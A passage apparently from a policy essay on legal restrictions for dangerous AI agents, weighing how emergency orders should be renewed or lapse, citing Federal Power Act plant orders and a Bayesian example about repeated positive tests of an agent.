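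An expiry date does little if renewal is easy. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order power plants to keep running in an emergency, and it can renew its 90-day orders without limit. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reports that the department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the next two years. The department kept seven plants available past their planned retirement dates, including a coal plant in Michigan that was a week from closing. The D.C. Circuit threw out an order for the Michigan plant because it rejected the department's view of what counts as an emergency.

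The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit the number of renewals either. Its requirement of fresh findings helps only if a court is willing to ask whether an "imminent" risk is still imminent after a year. The Atlantic Council would require new evidence for each renewal, but that could end a justified order. If Harrow refused to repair Mender, the danger would remain and there might be no new evidence. A finding that the old danger still exists should be enough for renewal, if someone has tested the agent again.

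Whether a restriction should lapse when an official misses the deadline also depends on the strength of the evidence. In the earlier invented example, an agent that tested positive had a 14% chance of being dangerous. A second, independent positive test raises that chance to about 57%. After one positive test, most restricted agents are harmless, so the restriction should lapse if the official misses the deadline. After two, it would be reckless to release the agent because an office was short of staff. The law could instead extend the restriction once, for perhaps 30 days, require notice to Congress and let the developer go straight to a judge. The clock should stop whenever the developer withholds access that testers need, because otherwise the developer could get its agent released by stalling.
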